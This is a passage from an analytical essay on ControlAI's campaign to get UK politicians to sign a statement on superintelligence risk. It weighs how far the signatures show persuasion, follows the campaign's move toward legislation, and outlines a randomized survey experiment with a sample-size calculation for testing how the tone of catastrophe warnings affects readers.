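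By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them in the Commons or the Lords and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that about 48.5% of politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it had recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate, with about three people doing the work. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

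The signatures are good evidence against the staffers' prediction, because politicians signed the statement even though it used an alarming word and cited AI executives among its authorities. The signatures are much weaker evidence that the alarm persuaded anyone. Politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more interested in it than those who decline, so some of the 48.5% may have needed little persuading. Other campaigns cannot replace a control group, because they dealt with different subjects in different years and often asked for a different kind of support.

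García Martínez herself names two other causes. Deepfakes had become a visible problem, especially after new tools made sexualised images easy to create and spread, and AI was advancing fast enough for politicians to notice it in daily life. Both could have made politicians more receptive over those months, even without any briefing.

ControlAI could have separated these causes by listing politicians and inviting a random half of them six months before the rest. Any difference between the halves during those six months would have shown the effect of the invitations. ControlAI could also have tested the staffers' advice by giving some politicians a version without the word "extinction".

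The wording also made the statement easier to sign than it sounds. The first sentence reports what other people have said, so a politician who doubted the danger could still agree that it was accurate. In the last sentence, signatories ask the government to do something it had already promised. Signing did not commit anyone to ControlAI's own goal of prohibiting superintelligence, which is far more drastic.

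One politician interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, García Martínez has tried to mention practical next steps earlier in the conversation. Kim Witte's work on fear would support this approach, though politicians have options that most frightened people don't, such as asking a question in Parliament or proposing a law.

### From a signature to a law

Clicking on a link takes a moment, and an assistant may be the one who does it. Signing a statement is a bigger commitment because the politician's name is public and opponents can quote the statement. But signing doesn't require politicians to choose between safety and other things they care about, such as investment in their constituency. Voting on a bill does, because the bill specifies which companies must comply, what happens if they don't, and who pays for enforcement. Politicians who agree that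 AI is dangerous can disagree about these details, and their party leaders may tell them how to vote.

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed amending a cyber security bill to let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, when the statement was heading for about 46 signatures from MPs. The others might still have voted for the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

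Sobel also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The campaign had reached more prominent supporters by then. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported in July that the peer and former MP Luciana Berger was leading its effort in London.

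Ministers decide which bills get enough time, and the AI industry has far better access to them. lgonza and a co-author used official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 to count ministerial meetings about AI. They found at least 530 with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. A lab leader's private conversation with a minister may therefore affect a law more than his public warnings do, but none of these studies measures what happens in such a meeting.

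### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Two other studies come close to the missing experiment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave each AI expert one of four passages. Three were a summary of fears about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an older warning that dealt mainly with other technologies. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The passages differ in author and argument as well as tone, so the survey couldn't isolate the effect of tone.

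*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how framing AI's environmental impact as either good or bad affected the beliefs and policy preferences of a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Researchers could adapt that design to test warnings of catastrophe.

A good test would present one short warning in either a calm or a dire version. Some readers would be told it came from Amodei, and others that it came from a university scientist. Half would see a version ending with a request for a disclosure law, and half a request for a limit on the speed of AI development, making eight combinations in all. Readers would then say separately whether they thought the risk was real, the speaker was sincere and the proposal was good.

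The experiment would need about 3,100 people if the dire version changes one of these answers by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about a third of the average effect in Melanie Tannenbaum's review of frightening messages. A sample of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold, with about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or roughly 1,570, people for each of the two versions.

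Testing whether a dire tone hurts an executive more than it hurts a scientist is harder, because the researcher has to compare two uncertain differences. Detecting a gap of the same size takes about four times as many people, or 12,500. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more than that, so a test on the public is feasible. The United States has only about 7,300 state legislators, and most would probably not answer, so a similar test on them could detect only much larger effects.
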